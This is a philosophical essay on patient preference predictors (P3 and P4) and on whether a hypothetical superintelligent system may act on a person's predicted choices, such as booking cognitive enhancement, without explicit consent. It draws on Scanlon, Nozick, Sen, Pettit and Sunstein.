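Hospitals have to act on hypothetical consent every day. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a woman called S, who is 26 and married. Her heart stops, and the lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and a tube keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

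In many countries, a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient like S, is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and the moral claim that the right choice is the one she would have made. Surrogates find the question distressing and often get the answer wrong.

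In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called the patient preference predictor, or P3. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. They would then work out which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost the ability to decide, her doctors would enter her characteristics, and the program would return the probability that she would want a given treatment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a forerunner of the idea, in which a doctor might be told, for example, that 90 percent of people like her patient would want a breathing tube.

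The method is close to Porat and Strahilevitz's plan for contracts, but it uses survey respondents in place of guinea pigs. Rid and Wendler considered using the prediction as a default. In the mildest version of their plan, doctors and family would only discuss the prediction. A "weak default" would settle the treatment unless the surrogate objected, and a "strong default" would settle it unless there were compelling reasons to think that the prediction contradicted the patient's values. The weak default resembles the arrangement for Ana, except that the surrogate holds the veto instead of the patient.

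Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, want to replace the survey with the patient's own records. Their personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, would use a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what words come next. Engineers would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the patient's medical records and on things she had written, such as emails and blog posts, so that its output resembles hers. They could give the medical records more weight by training the model on them more times than on, say, her shopping history.

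Doctors could then use the model to predict which treatment she would choose, how sure she would be and how much she would want her family involved. Earp and colleagues suggest other sources of data. Healthy people could answer questions about imagined illnesses at a regular checkup, or play phone games that force them to trade one value against another. Relatives could answer questions once the patient no longer can. The engineers could also start from a model trained on survey data from the whole population, which would combine the P4 with the P3.

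The two programs might disagree about S. If most young women of her background would refuse the feeding tube, the P3 would predict that she would too. A P4 might infer from her own writing that she would probably want to continue. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. Another team has built something similar with different methods, and reports that it predicts choices about as well as surrogates do.

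### Whether it matters how the system knows

The P4 was largely a response to the complaint that the P3 would use the wrong kind of evidence, even when it got the right answer. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared the P3's predictions to a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus runs a man over, and the Blue Bus Company owns 99 percent of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that fact alone, although civil cases normally require only that a claim be more likely than not. The court learns nothing from the figure about how this company trained its drivers or maintained its brakes. Sharadin thinks it is similarly disrespectful to treat a patient's preferences as if her demographic group fixed them, when she could have formed and revised them for her own reasons.

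Supporters of the patient preference predictor (P3) reply that predicting a choice is different from saying what caused it. If people born in the Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often, the program can use that fact without anyone assuming that birthplace causes the refusals. Supporters also point out that the program would use every available predictor, and that unless the prediction is binding, the family can explain how the patient differs from others like her.

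Their best reply is that courts start from a presumption. The company is not liable until someone proves that it is, so requiring strict proof makes sense. Doctors would use the P3 when nobody knows what the patient wanted and neither treatment is clearly better for her, so there is no presumption to overcome and any evidence is better than none. This seems right for many patients, but it doesn't apply to Ana. Surgeons don't alter people's minds without a reason, so the system has to overcome a presumption before it enhances her, and the evidence that 99 percent of similar people say yes looks a lot like the evidence about 99 percent of the buses. The prediction about Ben only confirms what the presumption already required.

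The philosopher Stephen John argues that respect requires using only considerations that the patient herself would accept as reasons. He imagines an elderly, observant Catholic who would want her religion to influence her treatment but not her age. A patient preference predictor would use both. The usual answer is that the program uses her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for or against the treatment. If you could win a million dollars on a game show by having your spouse correctly guess your medical choices, you would probably want your spouse to use anything that helped, including facts about you that you consider irrelevant to medicine.

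That is a good answer for anyone who cares only about the result. To see whether anything else matters, suppose two systems both correctly predict that Ana would accept enhancement. One bases its prediction on the fact that 90 percent of people with her age, job and shopping habits accept. The other bases it on her reasons for accepting, drawn from her diaries. The procedure would fit her values equally well in both cases, so the source of the prediction does not affect whether she ends up alienated.

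But the system that uses Ana's shopping habits would book the procedure for ten people like her, nine of whom would want it, whatever any of them valued. If Ana lost interest in self-improvement but kept buying the same groceries, it would still book the procedure for her. Respecting someone's values surely involves being guided by them, and only the system that read her diaries is guided by Ana's. The system that uses her shopping habits also can't tell whether she would accept out of deep commitment or out of embarrassment, which is the distinction that matters most on Enoch's account.

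A correct prediction can matter more for one person than for another. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses an argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney about two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse blood. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, isn't very observant and has already belonged to several religions. Brudney thinks that the refusal should be nearly decisive for the devout patient but may carry relatively little weight for the recent convert. The weight depends on how stable the patient's values have been, how well they fit together, how far the patient affirms them on reflection and how committed to them the patient was. A system could in principle estimate all of these for Ana, but a prediction that she would say yes doesn't include them.

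### Whether satisfying preferences is respecting autonomy

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could not respect a patient's autonomy, however accurate it was. In his view, respecting autonomy can't simply mean delivering the right treatment. He thinks a P4 could still be worthwhile because it might honor a patient's unique identity or ease the family's burden.

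Annoni's main argument is that if doctors can respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by following her presumed values, they should be able to do the same for a conscious patient. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, and still respect her autonomy, as long as it was reasonable to assume she would prefer it. Nearly everyone agrees that this would violate her autonomy, so Annoni concludes that following a patient's presumed values does not respect her autonomy, even when she is unconscious.

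Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that respect takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's current choices have priority, and deceiving her undermines those choices even if the deception fits her values. An unconscious patient has no current choices to undermine, so following the values she held when she could decide respects her autonomy more than relying only on other people's opinion of what is best for her. They add that nobody can foresee every situation, so even advance directives, in which people say beforehand how they want doctors to treat them, would fall short if autonomy always required explicit consent at the time.

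According to Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Annoni disagreed, replying that the patient must have expressed the preference through "some specific act of self-determination". Funer and Hempeler find support for a similar view in the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is more than good evidence of what someone wants. Signing one is itself a decision, as signing a will is. A man who has told everyone for thirty years that he wants his niece to have his piano hasn't left it to her until he puts it in his will.

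Enoch's distinction between sovereignty over a choice and the choice's fit with the person's values resolves much of this dispute. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* also draws this distinction in discussing the P3. Annoni is mostly discussing sovereignty, which he rightly says no prediction can exercise for someone. Earp and colleagues focus mostly on whether the treatment fits the patient's values, and they are right that this still matters when she can no longer decide.

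Their answer to the placebo example also limits how far anyone can extend their proposal. Ana is in nearly the same position as the patient who gets the placebo, since she is competent, nobody has asked her, and the system acts on a presumption about what she would prefer. Nobody has lied to her, though, and she can refuse, so Sunstein could fairly say that the system is not overriding any choice of hers. That makes her treatment much less objectionable than the placebo. But if the system did not notify her of the booking clearly and in good time, the difference would mostly disappear, because a patient who doesn't know what is in the pill can't refuse it either.

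### Whether the prediction is needed at all

Marchegiani argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful, depending on what the patient left behind. In her hypothetical example, a car crash leaves Alice unconscious and brain-damaged. Alice might survive with life support, but she would be completely paralyzed. A month earlier, in a long and serious conversation, she had written to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than living that way. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more by reading the message, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign of whether she was joking.

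If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer, using patterns that the original model learned from other people's text. It then works like a P3, but is worse because her family will think that the answer came from her. Marchegiani considers mixed evidence the most realistic case. Alice might have spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support and often repeated its teaching, but recently confided doubts to a friend. The model would probably reproduce the opinion that appeared most often in its training data. Earp and colleagues suggest giving important documents extra weight, but this doesn't solve the problem, since both opinions come from private conversations with people close to her.

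Marchegiani would rather have a program that searches the patient's records and shows the family the patient's own statements, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. She admits this would be worse for privacy, since a relative looking for the patient's views on life support might learn about an affair.

Marchegiani's argument is convincing about fine-tuned language models, but the two alternatives leave out indirect evidence. Alice might never have mentioned life support but have given up a good job to live near the mountains, written that she felt trapped after a week indoors with a broken ankle, and spent years happily looking after a paralyzed uncle. A search could find all of this, but somebody would still have to work out what it implied, and a program might do that better than a grieving family. Marchegiani accepts in a note that a P4's accuracy without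 direct evidence is an empirical question, though she thinks a P4 would have to do significantly better than her search program to make up for being harder to check.

A superintelligence might avoid most of these problems. It could weigh Alice's recent doubts properly, explain its reasoning, quote the messages it relied on and say when it was guessing. But the objection that the prediction is unnecessary becomes stronger in Ana's case, because the system can ask her what she wants. Marchegiani argues that when such direct evidence exists, we should look at it instead of simulating it.

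### Ana and Ben can answer

The medical debate is about patients who cannot speak for themselves. S will not be able to say whether she wants the feeding tube, and her doctors can't avoid deciding, because continuing to feed her is also a decision. According to Funer and Hempeler, surrogates should first follow anything the patient said in advance, then what she would probably have wanted, and only then what would be best for her. This order applies only when the patient can't decide for herself. Predictions belong in the second step because nothing better is available, but Ana can make her own decision, which is better than relying on a prediction.

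Part of the case for prediction holds despite this difference. Enoch thinks that deep commitments matter whether or not a patient is conscious, so it still matters that enhancement fits Ana's. If the system had altered the mind of someone whose religion forbade it, and she had failed to object only out of inertia, it would have done something much worse. His reply to the by-product argument also holds, since it doesn't depend on whether the person is awake. But because Ana is awake, we can't assume that fitting her deep commitments is enough. Enoch says that talk of sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious, which is why a prediction can settle so much in a hospital.

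Ana also differs from S in that she could confirm the system's prediction today. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, and that even patients who recover may have been changed by their illness. They therefore propose testing predictors mainly on healthy people, by comparing the predictions with what those people say they would want in imagined situations. The system could also show Ana its prediction and reasons before she answered, much as some commentators suggest using a P4 to draft an advance directive that the patient then corrects.

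If the system never tells Ben that enhancement is available, he keeps the mind he would have chosen to keep, but he loses the chance to consider the offer and turn it down. S's doctors could not have given her that chance.

Ana would be more like S if the procedure were possible only tonight and she was asleep on a plane. Her predicted choice would then be the best guide anyone had. Enoch describes someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and doesn't share a language with the only person who knows the danger. It may be permissible to hold him back, because he would not want to cross if he knew. But this justifies holding him only until an interpreter arrives, and a superintelligence can usually ask Ana right away whether she would like a better memory.

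## The case that the person must do the deciding

If a system can already predict correctly what a person will choose, asking her gives it no new information, so anyone who thinks it should still ask has to explain what her answer is for. T. M. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1988) gives three reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their choices, and a prediction can satisfy only one of them.

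### Why people want a choice

Scanlon likes to order his own food in restaurants because his response to the menu is a good predictor of what he will enjoy. He calls this the predictive value of choice. His response is a worse predictor if he is drunk, doesn't know the cuisine or wants to impress his companions with his French. In an exotic restaurant with friends who know the food, he may enjoy his dinner more if one of them orders it.

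Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to get something she likes if she picked it. His choice shows how he feels about her, how well he remembers her tastes and how much trouble he took. He calls this demonstrative value. For the same reason, he wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do the job better. He feels this even more strongly about choosing his career and how to live.

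Choice has symbolic value when people expect competent adults to decide something for themselves, because having someone else decide for you suggests you aren't one. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he would enjoy someone else's choice more, to avoid showing the table how little he knows about food. In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he mentions teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes.

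Accurate prediction can completely replace the predictive value of choosing. Choosing has that value only to the extent that it gets people what they want better than other methods do, and a system that always predicts Ana's choice correctly does as well as letting her choose. A system that predicts what she would choose if she were informed may do better.

It can't do the same for demonstrative value. Suppose a gift service correctly predicts which necklace Scanlon would have picked and sends it to his wife. The necklace still reflects his taste, because the service worked from it. But he didn't remember the date or spend an afternoon thinking about her, so the necklace shows at most that he is the sort of husband who would have done so.

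A correct prediction could also take away symbolic value, though this depends on custom. If most adults decide for themselves whether to alter their minds and the system asks everyone except Ana, it treats her as less competent than her neighbors. Nobody is singled out this way if the system asks no one. Scanlon similarly argues that laws restricting people for their own good are easier to accept when nearly everyone tends to make the mistake in question. People might still feel that the system treats all of them like children, but that complaint is hard to express in Scanlon's terms, because he compares a person with what others expect of people like her.

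Ana can also refuse, which preserves much of the symbolic value. A diner may want the waiter to hand her a menu even if she plans to let her friend order, because being given the menu shows that the decision is hers to delegate. A clear notice with an easy way to cancel similarly shows that the decision is Ana's. It preserves less of the demonstrative value, since failing to reply to a message rarely expresses much about a person.

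Sometimes people would rather an outcome didn't reflect their choice. Scanlon would prefer not to decide whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger. If Ana wants a procedure to improve her memory but her husband hates the idea, she might be relieved to find that the system had booked it without asking her. A default would then suit her better than a question, even if answering the question took no time.

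On Scanlon's account, a choice can be worth making even if a machine can foresee it with certainty. He says that the value of a choice depends on its connection to what the person actually prefers and values, not on its being free of outside causes. A wife may know exactly which restaurant her husband will book for their anniversary and still be pleased that he booked it. Likewise, Ana's yes would express just as much about her if the system had predicted it.

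### Predicting who wants to be asked

People differ in how much they care about choosing. Scanlon considers it a trivial loss if a car buzzes at him until he fastens his seat belt, while others resent it. He says that when we argue about laws and institutions, we don't know how much each person values a given choice, so we use rough standard values. We assume that people care a great deal about choosing what they wear and whom they live with, and much less about choosing what other people wear.

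A superintelligence might know how much each person values making her own choices. It could then predict who wants to be asked about enhancement, ask them, and set defaults for everyone else. This naturally extends Sunstein's proposal, and it would answer much of Scanlon's argument, because those who valued choosing would get to choose. But Scanlon points out that people also differ in how much they value having the choice whether to have a choice. If the system predicts that Ana is happy not to be asked, and so doesn't ask her, it has decided for her whether she gets to choose. It could predict that she wouldn't mind that either, but then it would be making another decision for her, and so on.

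Scanlon's test is whether an institution can be justified to each person it affects on grounds that the person couldn't reasonably reject. He thinks people can reasonably demand to shape their lives by choosing under fairly good conditions, at least when others could easily provide them. For enhancement, a superintelligence could easily provide excellent conditions by patiently explaining the procedure to everyone at once. The only argument for not asking people is that it would save a little time. That is a decent reason for phone settings, but a person could reasonably reject it when the question is whether to alter her mind.

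### The result machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, raises a related worry with a series of imaginary machines. The first is a tank in which scientists can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great novel. He thinks most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, partly because they want to do things and to be a certain sort of person. He then adds a transformation machine, which turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. People also want to make a difference to the world, so he adds a result machine, which produces any result you would have produced.

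With all three machines, you could have the experiences, the character and the effects of a full life, but Nozick still finds something missing. "What is most disturbing about them is their living of our lives for us," he writes, and he suggests that we want to live our lives ourselves. In 1989, he adds that we also want to choose freely in reality, not just seem to.

A system that carries out Ana's decisions before she makes them is a kind of result machine, but the comparison is a weak objection to a single booking. If the machine wrote the book Ana would have written, it would take away months of work that she might have cared about more than the book. With enhancement, surgeons do the work whether Ana or the system books the procedure, so the system takes over only saying yes. If the procedure then helps Ana write the book herself, she does more of what Nozick values.

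The comparison with Nozick's experience machine is more troubling if the system also picks a person's job, home and friends. Her right to refuse each default doesn't entirely remove the worry. People in Nozick's tank also keep some control, because they come out every two years for a few minutes or hours to choose their next experiences, but this would reassure hardly anyone who dislikes the tank. Someone who could have cancelled any of ten thousand defaults, and never cancelled one, might reasonably wonder how much of her life she has led herself.

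It is hard to say how much a person must choose for herself in order to live well. G. A. Cohen accused the economist Amartya Sen of an "athletic" view of people, on which a life goes well only if they actively bring about most of what is good in it. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defends Sen by denying that he holds this view, but agrees with Cohen that it would be a bad one. People can live well while others look after many things for them. Nozick's machines make it plausible that a person has to do some of her own living, but they don't show that this has to include enhancement. Scanlon's remarks on careers and ways of life give a better reason to think it does, because the choice may reveal a lot about who she is.

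The same goes for Ben. If he believes in living with the mind he was born with, turning down an offer of enhancement would express that belief. If he never gets an offer, he hasn't refused anything, much as someone on an island without alcohol hasn't given up drinking.

### How an outcome comes about

Sen thinks economists have neglected the difference between getting something and choosing it. Sen (1987) explains in *Freedom of Choice* that in standard consumer theory, a shopper's range of options matters only because of the option she picks. Under that theory, she would be exactly as well off if every other option vanished. Sen doubts this, because freedom may be valuable in itself as well as for what it produces.

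This complaint is weak against Ana's default, since she can still have or refuse the procedure. It is stronger against Ben's. He can have enhancement if he asks for it, but he won't know to ask if nobody tells him it exists.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made and on who makes it. "Enhanced" and "enhanced because I decided to be" are then different outcomes. Suppose Ana ranks three possibilities in this order:

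1. The surgeons enhance her after she says yes.
2. Nobody enhances her.
3. The surgeons enhance her without anyone having asked.

Ana would say yes if the system asked her, so its prediction is correct. But if it acts on the prediction without asking, she gets the outcome she likes least. With different preferences, she might prefer the default to being left alone, but she would still rather be asked.

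A supporter of personalized defaults can accept all of this, as long as the system predicts Ana's whole ranking, so Sen's objection applies only to systems that predict just her answers. Scanlon's and Nozick's arguments go further. Nozick says that a real connection to the world matters whether or not we want it. If actually choosing is part of that connection, Ana would be missing something even if she didn't care about choosing. This claim is much more contentious, and Nozick's examples mostly show that people do want that connection.

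Sen also observes that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. Ana may have no settled view about enhancement. She would say yes if the system forced her to answer today, but she doesn't have to answer yet. The system can predict that answer correctly while she is still undecided, and acting on it would end her thinking about whether to do it. A better system would predict that she would ask for another month to decide.

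### Letting a default stand

Sunstein's side has a good reply to these arguments. Ana isn't in a tank, and nobody has hidden anything from her. If she knows about the booking, could cancel it and lets it go ahead, she has controlled what happened just as much as if she had signed a form.

Pettit's reading of Sen supports this. Sen held that a person can be free over some matter without making the choice herself, as long as what she would have chosen determines the result. He called this indirect liberty, and his example was an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she would have refused it, even though they think it would improve her chances. Pettit agrees but adds that the patient's preference must control the result, so it isn't enough that she happens to get what she wants.

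Pettit also describes how someone can be in control without doing anything. For example, a taxi passenger who likes the driver's route may say nothing, though she would speak up if he took a wrong turn. In Pettit's terms, she has virtual control of the route, because she leaves the driver alone only because he is going the way she wants. If she were asleep, the taxi might follow the same route, but she would no longer be controlling it.

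So Ana has virtual control only if she knows about the booking and lets it stand because it suits her. Pettit also sets two tests for whether a preference is decisive. One is that the person must get what they prefer, whichever option that is. A prisoner who comes to like prison gets what he wants, but he fails this test because he would be locked up even if he hated it. Ana passes, since the system would have left her alone if she had preferred that.

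The other test is that Ana's getting what she prefers mustn't depend on someone's favor. Pettit denies that a servant is free when his kind master lets him do as he pleases, because the master can withdraw that permission at any moment. Ana's veto works only because a far more powerful system chooses to honor it. This is a serious worry about living alongside a superintelligence, but it doesn't count in favor of asking for her consent, because her "no" would then depend on the system's goodwill in the same way.

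The reply also makes it harder to defend defaults as a way to save effort. Doerfler points out that a default helps people only if they accept it somewhat unthinkingly. A driver who works out every possible route before accepting the one her GPS suggests has gained nothing from the GPS. If Ana has to think about enhancement before her silence counts as control, the default saves her only a one-word answer. It saves her much more effort if she doesn't think about it, but then it is much harder to say that she was in control.

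### Four versions of Ana

Suppose the system messages Ana on a Monday to say that it has booked her procedure for Friday of the following week and that she can cancel with a one-word reply. Imagine four versions of Ana. None of them replies, all four would have said yes if asked, and all four end up with a better memory.

Which of them decided depends on what deciding is. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan takes an undemanding view, on which you decide when you form an intention, settle a practical question or make up your mind about what to do. He is writing about medical patients, and he separates whether they have made a decision from whether they understood enough for doctors to act on it. A groom too in love to see the problems in his relationship can still decide to marry. On this view, Ana doesn't have to reason well to decide, but she does have to settle the question.

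The first Ana reads the notice at breakfast, concludes that she wants the procedure and puts her phone away. She has decided, even though she did nothing to bring the procedure about. People often decide to let things happen, like a tenant who sees that her lease will renew in June and is content to stay. Ana may feel less responsible for the result than if she had written back. Doerfler notes that drivers stuck in traffic feel worse if they ignored the GPS than if they followed it. Feeling less responsible might make the decision express a little less about her, but it doesn't mean that somebody else made it.

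The second Ana reads the notice, plans to think about it at the weekend and forgets. In a very similar example of Scanlon's, the owners of his gym are closing it and will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. He means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets, and the owners give them away. He never decided to part with his racquet, yet he has no grounds for complaint. Scanlon concludes that whether people had a choice often matters more than whether they made one.

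The second Ana had a choice too, but her position differs from Scanlon's. The gym's owners had to empty the lockers and could be expected to wait only so long for him to collect his shoes. There is no such deadline for improving Ana's memory. The owners also couldn't know that Scanlon would forget, whereas a system that can predict Ana's answer can probably predict that she won't get round to giving it. If the system goes ahead anyway, it relies on her forgetfulness when it could have sent a reminder, so there is little justification for acting before she has decided.

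It would be different if she remembered on Thursday night, knew what would happen in the morning and went to bed. She might feel that she was putting off the question, but she would have settled it, because by then doing nothing would mean having the procedure.

The third Ana never reads the notice. She hasn't decided anything, and whether she had a choice depends on how hard the system tried to reach her. Scanlon imagines a town that must move hazardous waste. Officials put up fences and signs, and warn people by radio, mail and loudspeaker. One man hears none of the warnings, goes for his usual walk and breathes in the chemicals. Scanlon thinks the officials did enough for him, because they couldn't have made such an accident less likely without enormous expense. A woman who heard the warnings and climbed the fence to watch is responsible for her injury in a way that he isn't.

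The third Ana resembles the man on his walk, except that the system could easily have done more. It could have phoned her or postponed the booking until she opened the message. Scanlon does accept that people can sometimes bind themselves without knowing it. A climber who signs a gym's waiver without reading it carefully may still have no right to complain to the gym if he is hurt. But he should have understood what the form was. A woman who ignores one more message from a system that writes to her every day has much less reason to suspect that it concerns brain surgery.

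The fourth Ana sees what the notice is about but doesn't consider whether she wants to be enhanced. The system has been right about her for years, so if it predicts that she would say yes, she is happy to accept that. She has decided to let the system settle the matter. This can be sensible, and she arguably has virtual control, since she would step in if she stopped trusting the system. Scanlon does much the same when he lets his friends order dinner.

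Ana's trust in the system, however, differs from a patient's trust in her surgeon. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best relies on his judgment that the operation is a good idea. The system has only predicted that Ana would agree to enhancement if she considered it, and she hasn't considered it because she trusts the system. Nobody may have considered whether she should have the procedure. A system that makes its prediction by working through the reasons as Ana would weigh them comes closer to addressing that question, but one that relies on what people like her chose doesn't address it at all. Ana has chosen to let the system decide, but it would be a stretch to say that she chose to be enhanced.

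So only the first Ana has clearly decided to have the procedure. But nobody can tell the four apart from outside unless the system can also predict what they were thinking. Asking each of them to reply "yes" would distinguish them with little effort. The first Ana would need only a moment to reply, the second would get more time, and the surgeons would not operate on the third until she had read the message. The fourth could write back that she was happy to go along with the prediction.

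Doerfler would warn against expecting too much from this, since he argues that people who have to choose often do it carelessly, and that many voters can hardly be said to think when they vote. Scanlon imagines someone rushing to finish a project who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms, and later wonders whether they included giving Bill Gates half his income. An Ana who taps "yes" between two other messages has thought less than the Ana who considered the notice at breakfast and said nothing. Asking can't make people think, but it does stop the system from treating a forgotten message as an answer, which is the problem with defaults for the second and third Ana.

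Scanlon thinks that when the stakes are high, as with marriage or signing away a fortune, perhaps only explicit and deliberate consent will do. His reason is that nothing less gives people enough protection against very serious results they don't want. A supporter of defaults could reply that Ana doesn't need to be asked, because a correct prediction already protects her from such a result.

I think most people would answer that Ana has to judge the arrangement before she knows whether the system is right about her. A person deciding which rules to live under can't assume that every prediction will be correct, so she has good reason to insist on explicit consent for changes to her mind. If she could be certain the predictions were correct, that reason would disappear, leaving only the demonstrative and symbolic value of choosing, which matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all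 to others.

### What experiments could show

Whether people value deciding for its own sake is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread. Most people in Sunstein's surveys rejected predictive shopping, but Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly welcomed it, as Doerfler reports. Sunstein suggests that young people are more comfortable with the technology.

Doerfler suspects that the students were richer. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47 percent of Americans either couldn't cover a $400 emergency expense or would have to borrow or sell something to do it. For people in that position, a $20 charge in the wrong week is a problem, and they may want to decide when to buy toilet paper for that reason alone. If they were protecting their bank balance, a system that could check the balance and wait for payday might satisfy them without asking, so their answers are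 poor evidence that they value choice for its own sake.

A laboratory experiment can separate these motives by measuring how much money people will give up to keep control. Suppose a player can pick one of two boxes herself or let an adviser pick, and the right box pays $10. She thinks she has a 70 percent chance of being right and the adviser has an 80 percent chance. Picking for herself is then worth $7 on average and delegating is worth $8, so she gives up an average of $1 if she picks for herself. The experimenter has to find out what she believes about her own chances, because otherwise a player who overrated her skill would look like one who cared about being in control.

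This price can be included in the earlier cost model. If deciding is worth *v* to someone, the net cost of asking her falls from *c* + *eL* to *c* + *eL* − *v*. When her own answer is right by definition, *e* is zero and the net cost is *c* − *v*. If *v* is then greater than *c*, asking her leaves her better off than even a perfect prediction would.

But we can't infer *v* for enhancement from a price measured with boxes. Nobody expresses her character by picking a box or feels humiliated if an adviser picks it for her, so the reasons that matter most for Ana are almost absent. That suggests *v* would be higher for her. On the other hand, a player who gives up a dollar because picking is fun may not give up anything important for the same pleasure. Experiments with small stakes can show that some people will pay to decide even when deciding gets them nothing else, which would count against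 the idea that they care only about results, but they can't show that people are right to care about deciding, or how much they would care when the decision is about changing their own minds.

Another difference from Ana's case is that the laboratory player knows she has a decision to make and can keep it or give it away. Her behavior may therefore be evidence about the fourth Ana, who knowingly left the decision to the system, but the third Ana never knew she had a decision to give away.

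## The view that people must first agree to be predicted

In the case where Ana trusted the system to predict her answer, she had at least chosen to leave the matter to it. This suggests a middle position, that a predicted default respects a person's agency if she has agreed to let the system predict her choices on that kind of matter. On this view, the system must not act on its prediction without her agreement, however accurate the prediction is.

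### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, argues that requiring people to choose is often paternalistic, though defenders of active choice usually think of it as the opposite. On his definition, an institution acts paternalistically when it doubts that people's choices will serve their welfare and tries to influence those choices for their own good. Some people would rather not choose, because they are busy, know little about the subject or don't want to feel responsible if things go badly. An employer that makes such a person pick a retirement plan, on the ground that choosing is good for her, overrides her choice to leave it to someone else. Sunstein doesn't count it as paternalism when a state makes drivers answer a question about organ donation, because the state's aim is to help patients who need organs.

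John Stuart Mill defended freedom of choice by arguing that people know their own situation better than officials do. Sunstein points out that a man who expects to choose badly, and would like a specialist to set his default, is also making a judgment about his own situation. He may be mistaken, perhaps because one bad experience has put him off choosing. But since people tend to be overconfident, those who think they would choose badly may well be right. However, Sunstein also cites a study that found more regret among people who went with a default than among those who chose actively.

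These arguments support respecting people who deliberately delegate, but they give much less support for acting on someone's silence. Sunstein notes that putting off a decision is different from choosing someone else to make it. Yet he also thinks it can be reasonable to infer that people who have expressed no view would prefer not to choose, and that inference is itself a prediction. He suggests that the strongest reason for making shoppers choose may be that nobody can yet predict their purchases reliably. If so, a bookseller who knew exactly which novels a customer would buy might be justified in sending them and charging her. On the middle position, the bookseller would still need her agreement, because he could know what she wants to read without knowing whether she wants him to spend her money.

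Sunstein comes close to the middle position with a proposal he calls simplified active choosing. A company would ask customers whether they want to pick a health insurance plan themselves or take the one that seems best for people like them. He admits that some customers won't want to answer that question either.

People may care less about permission than this suggests. Sunstein cites an experiment on end-of-life care in which researchers told people about the default and said they had chosen it because defaults affect decisions. The warning had essentially no effect on people's choices, which he takes as a sign that defaults don't make them uncomfortable. Another explanation is that many of them had no firm view, so the warning gave them no reason to switch. The people in the experiment also knew about the default, unlike the Ana who never opened her message.

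### Wanting the treatment but not the prediction

A prediction may need the person's permission even if it is certain to be right. Mainz, in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, raises this problem for the patient preference predictor (P3), which infers an unconscious patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In Funer and Hempeler's summary, patients may have preferences about how other people work out what treatment they would want. For example, a patient might want her doctors to remove a breathing tube but not want an algorithm to infer that preference.

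Making the program more accurate does nothing for her second wish, because her doctors would still be using an algorithm. A program that is right 70 percent of the time will probably satisfy her first wish, and a perfect program would always satisfy it, but both would frustrate the second.

Respecting the second wish does mean giving up more as the program becomes more accurate. Suppose she would like her sister to decide, and that her sister would be right 70 percent of the time and the program 90 percent. If the right treatment is worth 10 to her, using the program gains her 2 on average. She does better with her sister if keeping the algorithm out is worth more than 2 to her, or more than 3 if the program is perfect. An accurate enough program could therefore be better for her on balance and still leave her with a complaint. Mainz claims no more than this, since he calls his objection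 a pro tanto reason, one that counts against the predictor but that other reasons may outweigh.

Having the program predict the second wish too would raise the same problem. A personalized predictor (P4) would have to go through her emails to find out whether she minds an algorithm doing so. A P3 could rely on surveys of who objects, but it would still be an algorithm inferring what she wants. Earp and colleagues think the P4 does better than the P3 at using only information that the patient wouldn't reject as inappropriate, but that doesn't help someone who objects to any algorithm.

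A better reply in a hospital is that a patient could object to any method of deciding for her, including having her sister guess. Doctors have to use some method, so if she left no instructions, they can reasonably use the one that most patients prefer. The superintelligence can't give Ben this reply, because he could tell it which method he prefers.

### What patients and families would accept

Most patients seem willing to let their families use a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey in which a majority of patients supported the patient preference predictor (P3), provided it made their surrogates' predictions more accurate. The survey had 1,169 respondents, about 60 percent of the patients approached.

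Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. On the same condition, 21 of them supported the idea. One woman, who had decided for her husband, thought it might be reassuring to know that she wasn't alone. Several recommended the tool for other people but said they already knew what their own relative wanted. Howard and colleagues warn that such confidence is often misplaced, even after decades together. Some opponents thought that surrogates should do what is medically best, whatever the patient would have chosen. One opponent worried about bias against minorities, and others feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny patients expensive care.

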